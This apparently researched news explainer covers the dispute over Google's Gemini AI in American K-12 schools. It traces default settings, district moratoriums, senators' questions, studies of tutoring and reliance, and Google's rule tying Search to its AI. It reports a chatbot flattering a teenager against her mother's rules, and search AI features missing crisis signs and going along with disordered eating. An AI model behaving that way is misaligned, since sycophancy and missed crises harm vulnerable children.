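# Lawmakers' calls to investigate Google over AI in K-12 schools

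## Google in American classrooms, and the switching on of Gemini in August 2026

Google supplies laptops, classroom software and web search to a large share of American K-12 schools (kindergarten through high school, roughly ages 5 to 18). During 2025 and 2026 the company built more of its artificial intelligence (AI) into those products, and schools, parents and lawmakers began to dispute who decides whether children use it. On 1 December 2026 nearly 40 members of the US House of Representatives asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google. The same day, parents from eight states sued the company in a federal court in Texas, seeking an order to remove its AI, Gemini, from its school products. Leaders of the New York City Council have also challenged the company. The main grievance is the Search rule, under which a school that refuses Google's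 AI features cannot give its students Google Search. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced the rule for Google on 3 November.

A rule like that has force only if schools would struggle without Google. Whether they would depends a good deal on the product.

### What Google supplies

The hardware is the Chromebook, a cheap laptop that runs Google's operating system and is used mostly through a web browser. The software is Google Workspace for Education, a bundle of accounts and programs that a school or district manages for its students. It includes Google Docs, for writing and sharing documents, and Google Classroom, where teachers assign, collect and grade schoolwork.

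Google divides its services for schools into Core Services, which it provides under its agreement with the school, and Additional Services, most of which fall under the terms that apply to the general public. Google Search is an Additional Service. The Gemini chatbot has been a Core Service for all education customers since April 2025.

Chromebooks are used in about 80% of US classrooms, according to *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The AP did not clearly attribute the number, though the same sentence cites the parents' lawsuit for another figure. The figure is a share of classrooms, so it does not mean that four in five students depend on a Chromebook.

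The other common figure is 150 million, which Google gives as the number of students and teachers who use Google Classroom worldwide, according to the Associated Press report *Google will cut off search access for students* (ABC News, 2026). The parents suing Google say that more than 150 million students use its products in schools, and don't mention teachers. Neither figure is limited to the United States. For the United States, the parents estimate about 35 million children, according to *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026). That would be well over half of all American schoolchildren, but no court has tested the estimate.

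The figures for New York City, the country's largest district, are more reliable because they come from the buyer. *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) cites city officials as saying that the system has 1.3 million Chromebooks, with about 500,000 assigned to individual students and the other 800,000 in schools. Teachers post assignments to Google Classroom, and students write in Google Docs. Kelly Clancy, a parent in a coalition that wants a total ban on AI in the city's schools, said all three of her children have to use Classroom. She wants the city to wean itself off Google but thought it would be "incredibly difficult" to disentangle the schools from the company entirely.

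Some districts do leave Google, at least in part. Android Authority reported in 2026 that Kansas City's public schools were moving from Chromebooks to Apple's MacBook Neo. Changing laptops doesn't end a district's reliance on Classroom or Docs, since both run in a browser on almost any computer. Search looks easier to replace. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told Gould that the rival search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt in or out of AI, and by December schools were considering other search providers. Districts probably depend most on Classroom and Docs, where they keep their assignments and files, and least on Search, which the Search rule would take away.

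### Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google uses the name Gemini for both its family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Outside Search, students can come across Gemini in the Gemini app, which is the chatbot, and in Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), which answers questions about documents the user uploads. They can also find it in Gemini in Classroom, a tab in Google Classroom that works from the class's materials.

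Google Search also has AI features. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results. AI Mode answers questions in a conversation and also runs on Gemini models, so a student whose school has switched off the Gemini chatbot may still be using Gemini through Search.

The Google services a student sees depend on settings that a school or district administrator controls from a web page, the Google Admin console. Google treats every K-12 user as under 18 unless an administrator has labeled the account otherwise, and it restricts some services for under-18 accounts. The administrator also sorts accounts into organizational units, such as one for each school or age group, and turns each service on or off for a whole unit. A district can therefore give the Gemini chatbot to its high schools but not its elementary schools.

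The Gemini tab in Classroom depends on several settings at once. Under the rules in Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, our twelve-year-old sees it only if:

- her role in Classroom is "Student";
- the administrator has set Gemini in Classroom to On;
- the administrator has also turned on the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or both.

When the Classroom setting is on, the tab disappears only if both underlying services are off.

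In July 2026, administrators could turn off the Search service, which stopped students from using Search with their school accounts, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. This did not keep AI summaries away from students, who could still use some Search features, including AI Overviews, much as someone who was not signed in could.

The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reported that no setting removed the AI and kept Search, so a school that objected to the AI had to block Google's site. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had found that AI Mode readily completed homework for minors and repeated misinformation authoritatively. Google called the testing "narrow and ambiguous". The group tested only consumer accounts, not school accounts, which would be a serious weakness if Google had not confirmed that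 the AI experience is the same for all users.

### What changed in August 2026

Children could use the Gemini chatbot at school well before August 2026. From April 2025, the app was off by default for new K-12 customers, while existing customers kept their current setting (Google, *NotebookLM and the Gemini app are now Core Services*, 2025). Two months later, Google opened the app to school users of every age, with stricter content rules for those under 18 (Google, *The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). Administrators could still decide who got it.

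The tab inside Classroom arrived later. As late as March 2026, Google limited it to users their school had designated as 18 or over, which in practice excluded nearly everyone in K-12.

Google removed that limit in August. It had announced the plan in a blog post in June, and on 4 August Google (2026) gave administrators the details. The tab would be "On by default" for students of all ages, starting on 10 August on the web and 17 August on mobile devices. It moved the chatbot from a separate site to the page where students find their homework. Students can use it to turn course materials into flashcards, practice quizzes and study guides. They can also pick an assignment and have Gemini read its title, instructions and curriculum materials before they ask for help. A "Learn with Gemini" option appears when they hover over work that is due soon.

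A school had several ways to opt out. If it had already turned Gemini in Classroom off for students, it stayed off for all of them, including those under 18. Otherwise, an administrator could switch the tab off for the whole district, or put students under 18 in their own organizational unit and switch it off there. Turning off both the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook also worked.

Google also confined the tab to students whose administrators had already granted them access to Gemini services. This is the company's best answer to the charge that it forced the chatbot on anyone, but it is weakened by the fact that some of that earlier access also came from defaults. In August 2025 Google (2025) enabled NotebookLM by default for education customers. That same summer, LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a guide from a regional technology center for schools, told existing customers to opt out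 by 1 August if they did not want the Gemini app or NotebookLM turned on at the top level of their accounts. Since one underlying service is enough for the tab to appear, a district whose administrator changed no settings in either summer could have ended up with Gemini in its students' classrooms without anyone there choosing it. Nobody seems to have counted how many such districts there are.

Schools complained mostly about the timing. Google says that its June post gave them time to prepare and that they can turn Gemini off at any time, but the months between June and August are summer break. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, said he learned of the change from a news story. Ohio had just begun requiring every district to have a policy on when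 students and teachers may use AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, said schools normally get time to weigh a new tool before deciding on it, but here they had to decide almost at once.

Other companies were more cautious with minors. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI keeps students out of its free workspace for teachers, and its teen version of ChatGPT runs on personal accounts. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude. According to Jiang, that left Gemini as the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages through their schools.

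Martin himself made part of the case for Google's approach. He said nearly all of his students already had Gemini on their phones, so for him the question was who was learning to use it. A chatbot that works from the teacher's materials, inside an account the school can supervise, may well be better than the same chatbot on a phone at home. This supports offering the tab but does little to justify having it on before a school has looked at it. Google dropped the on-by-default setting in November, in the same announcement as the Search rule.

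### The September moratoriums

In the first days of September, about three weeks after the tab began to appear, the country's two largest school districts announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Both moratoriums cover other companies' products as well as Google's.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels announced New York City's ban on student use of generative AI on 2 September. It runs for the 2026-27 school year, applies through eighth grade (about age 14) and affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) gave a fuller account of the rules the night before, based on four anonymous sources' descriptions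 of a presentation. High school students may still make "limited" use of AI for subjects such as AI literacy and career readiness. Teachers may not use it for grading or for managing crises.

The same presentation also set out limits on screens. Most children from preschool through second grade would get no individual devices in class, and students in grades three to eight would have time limits on laptops. There are exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English, computer-based tests, e-books, coding assignments and robotics. Several of these seem to apply to the screen limits more than to the AI pause. Days before classes began, the city had not made clear which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). It is hard to tell, for example, whether the ban would cover a search engine that puts an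 AI summary above its results.

Los Angeles Unified School District went further on age, barring students in every grade from using generative AI while it reviews its AI policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Officials announced on 1 September that software now blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, which surprised parents and the district's own school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The ban applies mainly to devices the district owns (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*), so a student with a phone can get around it.

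Neither district has a record of keeping such a ban in place. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York followed in January 2023. According to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot by that May, and the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a looser policy in August. Los Angeles then launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed. The new moratoriums could be just as temporary.

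To enforce their rules, both districts had to deal with AI features in Google Search. New York disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issues to students, but AI Overviews kept appearing in search results, and in early November the city was still asking Google to turn them off. Los Angeles disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year and AI Overviews in November. The Next Web's all-or-nothing description was therefore too strong, at least for district-managed devices. Jack Kelanic, the Los Angeles district's chief information officer, drew applause at a school board committee meeting when he said the district was not bound to Google's products if the company's changes went against the district's priorities.

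### Who can investigate Google, and how

The officials who have taken up the matter have very different powers, and the Justice Department and the FTC have the strongest. The department's Antitrust Division enforces the federal antitrust laws. The FTC shares much of that work and also enforces the federal children's online privacy law and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. Either agency can send a company a civil investigative demand, a binding order to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify, and can ask a court to enforce it. The FTC can also order companies to report on their practices for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law.

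If an agency finds evidence against Google and the company will not settle, the agency has to bring a case to force a change to a product. The Justice Department must sue in federal court. The FTC can do the same or bring the case before its own administrative judge, and Google could appeal the result to the courts.

A congressional committee can also subpoena documents and testimony, and a witness who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. The committee can hold hearings, publish its findings and write bills, but it cannot fine Google or order it to restore Search to a school. Members of the majority party chair the committees and in practice control the subpoenas. Individual members have no subpoena power of their own, even when 40 of them sign together. In December 2026 the Democrats who led the call for a federal investigation were in the House minority.

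The New York City Council can hold oversight hearings and pass local laws, and the city charter lets its committees require testimony and documents. The mayor runs the schools through the chancellor, and a separate body, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on education contracts. The council can therefore put pressure on the people who buy from Google, but it cannot itself cancel the purchase.

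Lawmakers who cannot issue subpoenas mostly write letters. In a letter of inquiry, they ask the company questions. Google may answer in full, in part or not at all, with no legal consequence unless a committee later issues a subpoena. In a request for investigation, such as the House members' letter of 1 December, they ask an agency to investigate, and the agency may decline. An investigation begins only when an agency or a committee decides to open one, and opening one is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Justice Department and the FTC usually keep investigations confidential in the early stages, so weeks of silence after a request could mean that the agency has declined it or has already started work.

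## October 2026: two senators ask Google what its AI does to students

On 21 October 2026, seven weeks after the two districts announced their moratoriums, US senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the effect of the company's AI on schoolchildren. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 2 November, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026). Their main subject was harm to children. Because it was a letter of inquiry, Google could miss the deadline without penalty. Google had not yet announced the Search rule when the senators wrote.

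Both senators had tried to restrict chatbots before. In October 2025, Hawley introduced a bill, co-sponsored by Blumenthal, that would ban companies from giving minors AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Klein (2025), in *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI*, thought the bill would still let schools use chatbots made for learning, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. A month before the bill, Senator Bill Cassidy had written to Pichai about the safety of AI for young people. Cassidy (2025) called the promise of AI tools "enormous" but pointed to teenagers who had killed themselves after using AI platforms.

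Gemini in a school account doesn't fall clearly into either category in Hawley's bill. It is a general chatbot that the school provides for learning, but a student can ask it about algebra and then about troubles at home without leaving the page.

### The nine questions

The most detailed account of what the senators asked is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員質疑 Google 校園 AI 恐影響學童身心發展* (Wu [吳], 2026). Their concern about learning was that students had come to depend on AI for their schoolwork. They asked how much Google knew about that risk and what feedback it had received from teachers and families.

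The senators also asked whether Google's classroom AI had ever encouraged a minor to do something harmful, fostered emotional dependence, or missed signs that a student was suicidal or self-harming. They cited a Maryland teenager who was hospitalized after relying too heavily on Google's AI, and asked what stops the chatbot from having inappropriate emotional exchanges with children.

The senators also asked what Google had done with its own research, since some of its researchers had warned that AI could harm children's thinking and emotions. They asked why Google had made AI features the default on school devices and how much it had spent on marketing AI to schools. Defaults matter a lot because Chromebooks make up about 59% of the devices in American schools, according to Wu.

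Outsiders can't answer some of these questions. A school may know about its own students' conversations, but only Google could say how often its tools have missed a suicidal child across thousands of schools, or what its marketing budget is. Before Google had answered, Blumenthal said in the press release, "Children are paying the price." Targeted News Service carried the release the same day.

### The evidence the senators relied on

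The senators cited a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Google Pushed Gemini AI Into Schools, and Even Students Say It's Gone Too Far*. The Journal interviewed more than 60 teachers, school officials, parents, children and clinicians, and read more than a dozen of Google's research papers, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The Missing 'Tough Love' in AI for Kids*, an early October newsletter about the findings.

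The Journal described several students who relied on AI for schoolwork and did poorly. An eighth grader in Pennsylvania used Google's AI for algebra, got mostly B's during the year and then failed the final. In Miami, students with A's and B's in Advanced Placement Art History failed the exam and told their teacher they had used AI all year. A sophomore's grades in Virginia fell to C's and recovered after she stopped using AI.

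In the Maryland case, a high school junior with autism and ADHD complained to the chatbot about her mother's limits on screen time, and it called the rules "coercive control". Its reply began "You are absolutely right", according to transcripts the Journal reviewed. The student is probably the teenager the senators had in mind.

Cases like these are good evidence that AI can harm students but poor evidence of how often it does. A reporter who looks for harmed students will find some, but has little reason to write about those who used AI without trouble.

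The Journal's district-wide figures are also weak evidence that AI lowered scores. Reading proficiency in New York City fell 6 points in grades three through eight between 2025 and 2026. Scores in English, science and math fell in Boston and Denver, which had both promoted Gemini to teenagers. But the districts warned against blaming any one tool. The Gemini tab in Classroom can't explain the declines, because Google opened it to students under 18 only in August 2026, after the school year had ended. The Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were available earlier and could have contributed. Testing that would require comparing these districts with similar ones that used less AI.

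The material from Google's own researchers is more useful. At least some of it was already public, since Google published the two papers Parekh quotes in 2024. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, by more than 70 of the company's researchers, explains why a chatbot trained to be helpful may make a bad teacher. Such a chatbot gives away the answer too quickly, so students skip the practice. It also tends to agree with the user, which makes it slow to point out mistakes. Students who can get an expert-looking answer at any moment may develop "an illusion of mastery before it has been achieved".

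The same team trained a version of Gemini, LearnLM-Tutor, to teach. One of its principles was not to give away solutions too early. When the researchers trained it to be less agreeable, it got better at spotting mistakes and slightly worse at celebrating success. The other paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warned that chatty, humanlike assistants could leave children with "diminished intellectual engagement" and a "reduced sense of personal competence".

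These papers partly answer the senators' question about what Google knew. By mid-2024, a year before the company opened the Gemini app to school users of every age, its researchers had clearly described the risk of over-reliance and started work on a remedy. Their warnings give reasons to expect harm but do not measure it.

Mikel Rodriguez, a former Google research scientist, told the Journal that the company was running "an experiment on an entire generation" with no control group, which is a fair description of the rollout. But researchers elsewhere have run smaller experiments with control groups, and their results are more mixed than either side claims.

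### Google's response

In response, Google told reporters that teachers around the world use its technology every day because it helps them with problems in the classroom and improves results. The company said it develops its products with educators and leaves decisions about using them to teachers and administrators.

Wu describes the safeguards Google listed against emotional reliance. Google said it designed Gemini not to act like a companion, imitate intimacy or express needs of its own. It also trained the model not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to steer users toward objective information. A one-touch panel connects users in crisis with professional help. Google's charitable arm is giving $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines worldwide. The company added that Gemini is no substitute for clinical care.

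These safeguards describe how Google means Gemini to behave, but the senators had asked whether it had ever failed. The Maryland transcripts suggest that the training against agreeing with users doesn't always work. A chatbot that sides with a teenager against her mother's rules after hearing only her account is showing the agreeableness Google's researchers had warned about, even if her complaint isn't exactly a false belief.

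Google does not appear to have published a reply to the senators by the 2 November deadline or in the following month, and neither senator seems to have released one. It may have replied privately. On 3 November, the company announced its new controls for schools, including the end of the on-by-default setting for Gemini in Classroom, one of the practices the senators had asked about. Google did not explain in the announcement why it had adopted that setting. There is no sign that the letter caused the change, which Google had probably been preparing for more than two weeks.

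### Does AI help students learn, or only help them finish?

Researchers can measure whether a student who practices with AI can later do the work alone, but few have measured it well. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review published in March (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), drew on a collection of more than 800 papers. Only 20 gave strong causal evidence, which can separate the effect of the AI from other differences between students who use it and those who don't. None of the 20 tested students in American K-12 schools. Much of the research involved adults, other countries or a single session of about 20 minutes.

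Subject to those limits, Fesler and colleagues found that students did better in math practice, programming projects and writing while they had the AI, but the results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. AI tutors that reason step by step looked more promising than general chatbots.

One trial shows both halves of this. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, worked with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey over four 90-minute math sessions. In each session a teacher went over the topic, the students practiced, and then they sat an exam with no help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice:

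- the first group had only their notes and textbooks;
- the second also had a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT;
- the third had the same model with instructions to give hints and hold back the answer, plus notes from teachers on the correct solutions and common mistakes.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, and students who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as the books-only group.

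The 17% drop is the best experimental support for the senators' concern about schoolwork, and it fits the Journal's stories of good grades followed by a failed exam. Many students had asked the plain chatbot for the answer. They also did not think they had learned less than their classmates, a misjudgment very close to the "illusion of mastery" in Google's 2024 paper.

But the trial did not involve Gemini, and it used a 2023 model that often got the math wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would remove one source of harm but make copying more tempting. The result for the hint-giving tutor deserves as much attention as the 17% drop because it shows that design can prevent most of the damage, although students who used that tutor did only about as well as classmates who had no AI.

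Other trials have found a benefit. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group work and discussion. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to take students through them one step at a time.

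The result is striking because the researchers compared the tutor with good teaching. But they studied Harvard undergraduates, who are unusually able and motivated, and tested them soon after each lesson. A twelve-year-old who wants to finish her homework quickly may use the same tutor very differently.

The trial closest to Google's school products involved 165 students at five secondary schools in Britain. The LearnLM team at Google and the tutoring company Eedi (2025) describe it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. When students got stuck on a math problem, some got help by text chat from a human tutor. Others got it from LearnLM, a version of Gemini for teaching, with a human tutor checking every message before it was sent. The tutors approved about 76% of the AI's messages with little or no editing.

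The main test of learning was whether students could solve a new problem on the next topic. 66.2% of those helped by LearnLM did, compared with 60.7% of those who worked with a human tutor alone. So a Gemini-based tutor did at least as well as a person in preparing schoolchildren for work they did after the help ended. Google can reasonably cite this as evidence for its approach. But the trial was small, Google helped run it, and a trained adult checked the AI's messages before students read them, which nobody does for Gemini in Google Classroom.

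The November update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 strong causal papers, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of student tools took place in American K-12 schools, where the March review had found none, though the update warns against applying the findings to US schools in general. It covers papers published up to June 2026, two months before Google opened the Classroom tab to younger students, so none of them can have measured the tab's effect on children's learning.

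The research on teachers is more favorable. Fesler and colleagues report that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons spent less time planning, with no loss of quality. When AI gave human tutors regular feedback, instruction and students' results improved. These findings support Google's claim that its tools help in classrooms, and a district could use AI in these ways without giving any child a chatbot.

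### Google's November report and Guided Learning

Google set out its position in *AI in the learning era*, published on 3 November 2026. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company used that publication to announce that Guided Learning was coming to Google Classroom worldwide and would be piloted in Google Search at selected American schools.

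Guided Learning asks the student questions and takes her through a problem in steps, where the ordinary chatbot would give her a finished answer. Phillips presented it as a way to foster critical thinking. Designs of this kind did better in the Turkish trial and in the Stanford review, so the research supports Google's change, which addresses part of the senators' complaint.

Unlike students using Gemini, however, students in the Turkish trial could not switch from the hint-giving tutor to the plain chatbot. In *Gemini K-12*, its assessment of the version for schools, last updated in January 2026, Common Sense Media said Guided Learning showed promise but that students could return at any time to the regular mode, which would complete homework and write essays. A student under pressure to hand something in has a strong reason to switch, and those who most need the practice may be the most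 likely to do so.

Whether Guided Learning helps in Google Classroom therefore depends heavily on whether a teacher can stop students from turning it off. It would also help to know how many students keep using it when they have the choice. Google must have those numbers or could easily collect them. Google says its studies show that AI helps students learn when a teacher leads the instruction. That claim would be more convincing if Google could show the same for students working alone at night with the ordinary chatbot.

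### Emotional reliance

Researchers have less evidence on children's emotional ties to AI. In March, Fesler and colleagues found that few strong causal studies had examined students' emotional and social development. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, experiments on adults and tests in which researchers pose as children.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. A third of the teenagers had used companions for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance. About a third of those who had used one had discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person. These figures make the senators' concern look reasonable, even though the group has its own interest in the subject. But the survey asked about companions in general,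 so it can't show how many students confide in Gemini through a school account, or whether doing so harms them.

In the best-known experiment on the effects, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. By the end, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers had not assigned how much each person used it, so lonely people may have turned to it more. The study therefore doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely, and it is even weaker evidence about twelve-year-olds.

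The most direct evidence on Gemini in schools is the January assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), which gave the school version an overall risk rating of "High". The group credited Google with strong privacy protections but found that Gemini treated sixth graders the same as high school seniors and wrote at about an eleventh-grade level. Administrators could not turn off features the group considered risky, such as mental health support.

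It isn't obvious that schools should be able to turn all of that off. If a student types that she wants to die, a chatbot that changes the subject is worse than one that gives her a hotline number. The problem is a chatbot that goes on acting as her counselor for weeks. A school could reasonably want the chatbot to offer the number but not the counseling, and Google's crisis panel deals only with the former. The lack of adjustment for age is harder to defend, because Google offers the product to every grade. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney warned that the August change to the defaults could expose more children to the chatbot, which his group had rated high risk.

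Google's search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, did worse. The same group released its assessment of them on 15 July, according to *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, a summary from the California School Boards Association (CSBA). The testers found that the features missed clear signs of crisis, went along with disordered eating and celebrated substance use.

Google disputed the results, saying that the queries were contrived, that it could not reproduce many of the answers and that its own tests showed higher quality, according to ClassCloud, an education newsletter. The first objection has some merit, because testers who probe for failures will find more of them than ordinary use would produce. The assessment therefore can't measure how often Google misses real children in crisis. But clear signs of crisis are the easiest to catch, and even a low failure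 rate would matter in a product this widely used.

The same reviewers rated the Gemini chatbot a full tier better than the search features, so a district that turned off the chatbot and left Search alone could have removed the safer of the two. The ratings are also awkward for the senators' approach, because their questions centered on classroom tools and a distressed student may go to the search box first.

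In early November, a family made a more serious allegation in a lawsuit, blaming Google's AI at school for a girl's mental health crisis. The family alleged that she exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and ways to kill herself, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026). No court has tested the claim that the AI caused her crisis, and a girl who was already unwell might have written such messages to any chatbot. House members also raised concerns about student safety when they asked for a federal investigation on 1 December, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026). The family's case could produce evidence sooner than either letter because, if it survives Google's early motions, the family's lawyers can demand chat logs and internal safety tests, which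 the senators could only ask for.

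## November 2026: Google makes Search depend on accepting AI

On 3 November 2026, a day after the senators' deadline, Google announced that it would switch off four products for all K-12 student accounts and let each school decide whether to switch them back on. Three of them, the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom, are AI tools that most schools could do without. The fourth is Google Search, which schools can switch back on only if they accept the AI built into it.

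### What Google wrote and what Phillips said

Chris Phillips, Google's vice president and general manager for education, described the change in a blog post. Schwartz (2026) reproduced its main passages in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. Phillips wrote that the four products would be "entirely off" for K-12 students until an administrator enabled them. He presented this as a response to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers". Someone who read only the post would think Search was just another service that schools could turn on or off as they liked.

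Phillips stated the condition that angered people in a New York Times interview published the same day. He said that "search and A.I. are deeply integrated" and that if a school bans AI, its students "will not have access to search" and will see a message from their school that it isn't available. Later that month, the Associated Press noted the difference between the post and the interview in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (ABC News, 2026).

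After the Times story appeared, Google posted a clarification on X. According to Gould, the company said its announcements "give schools more choice, not less", and that schools could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately. A school can therefore have Search and still refuse the Gemini chatbot, contrary to some coverage. TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* (2026), for example, reported that schools would have to "fully embrace" Google's AI services or lose the search engine. But Google did not retract what Phillips had said. The switches are for whole products, and AI Overviews are part of Search.

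That leaves schools to choose between Search with AI and no Search at all. It isn't clear whether a school that turns Search on will still be able to turn off AI Mode, as New York and Los Angeles did this fall.

### The timetable and the new default

Google has not given an exact date for the changes. Phillips promised to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months", before they take effect. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) reported on 6 November that the company had set no effective date. Gould reports that Google expected the policy to start in early 2027, and Bhatia's *Google will let schools turn off AI* (2026) also gives 2027.

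Early 2027 falls in the middle of the school year, when both September moratoriums will still be in effect. In August, schools complained that Google had changed a default over the summer break. Schools have more notice this time, but teachers may have to change how their classes do research halfway through a course.

In August, a district that did nothing could end up with Gemini in its classrooms, but under the new rule it loses both Gemini and Search. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes the control as an "on/off" switch that schools will soon have to make a decision about. Turning Gemini off by default is a real concession, since many schools would never notice it was gone. They would notice the loss of Search on the first morning, and because the quickest fix would be to turn it back on, AI included, most of the pressure will be to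 do so.

### Guided Learning in Search

Google is also changing the AI in Search to take students through a topic in steps when its systems infer that they want certain kinds of homework help. Phillips said that a student who pastes in a complex physics problem, or asks for help writing a book report, would see prompts to think the work through before getting an answer. Google planned to pilot the change in selected American schools later in November and to expand it to other districts in the coming months, after teachers had given feedback. The company said on X that the step-by-step approach would apply to both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

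This responds to the criticism that Google's AI search features do students' homework for them. When Common Sense Media tested the features, they completed all 180 homework assignments, according to Torney. If Guided Learning works in Search, they should complete far fewer.

But Google has to recognize when a question is homework. A pasted physics problem is easy to spot, but a student who types "why did Rome fall" may be writing an essay or may just be curious. If Google guesses that she is curious, she could get a finished paragraph to copy. Guided Learning also does little about the features' failures in all five categories of severe harm in the same tests, including missed suicide risk. It doesn't help a district that has decided its younger students shouldn't use generative AI at all, because Gemini generates the step-by-step lessons too.

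### A district that wants links and no AI

Suppose a district wants its sixth graders to search for "mitochondria," get a page of links, and open Wikipedia or Encyclopedia Britannica themselves. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reports that Google first shows an AI Overview for that search, with a diagram and a short list of what mitochondria do. The overview cites Wikipedia and Britannica.

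Before the rule, a school had several options, none of them very good. It could disable AI Mode, but the AI summary would still appear at the top of the page. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues around the country had removed AI Mode from school devices.

As Google had told administrators, turning off the Search service did not remove AI Overviews either. Blocking Google's site would remove both the summaries and the links. The district's last option while still using Google was to add software that removed the summary from the page.

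| What the district does | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or turns Search on | Links, often with an AI Overview above them | The same, with step-by-step help for some homework |
| Turns Search off | Students can still search as if signed out, and still get AI Overviews | No Google Search; students see a message from the school |
| Adds software that removes AI Overviews | Links only, for as long as the software works | Unclear whether Google will allow it |
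| Moves to another search engine | Links only, if that engine lets the district turn its AI off | The same |

The rule does give this district a working off switch, which it previously lacked. Google's phrase "entirely off" and the message Phillips described suggest that AI Overviews will now disappear along with Search. Some of Google's critics had asked for roughly this outcome. Common Sense Media recommended that students stop using AI-powered Search until schools could disable the AI, according to The Next Web. Education Week (2026) reported in July that the organization also advised elementary school teachers to bar their students from Google Search.

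If the district leaves Search off, its students lose the search engine they know, along with Guided Learning in Search. They can still use the internet, as *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) points out, and the rule doesn't stop a class from using Britannica's site or a library database. But students will have a harder time finding pages when they don't already know where to look, which is a large part of what children use a search engine for.

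Giving up Google Search would also not rid the district of AI. In September, Education Week (2026) listed some other places where students encounter it, including Canva, PowerPoint, translation programs for English learners, and software that reads text aloud. The district would be removing one source of AI-written answers, though probably the one students see most often.

### Can Google separate Search from AI?

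Google's technical argument is that Search and AI are deeply integrated. This is true of the machine learning Google has used for more than a decade to interpret searches and rank pages, which it couldn't remove without changing the search engine. Schools object to the text that AI writes above the links, not to this machine learning, and Los Angeles has shown that students can have the links without that text.

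Los Angeles Unified had already disabled AI Mode on student devices when Google announced the rule. A week later the district was still reviewing the announcement, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). On Friday 13 November, several members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a group that campaigns to limit screen time, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from the district's devices.

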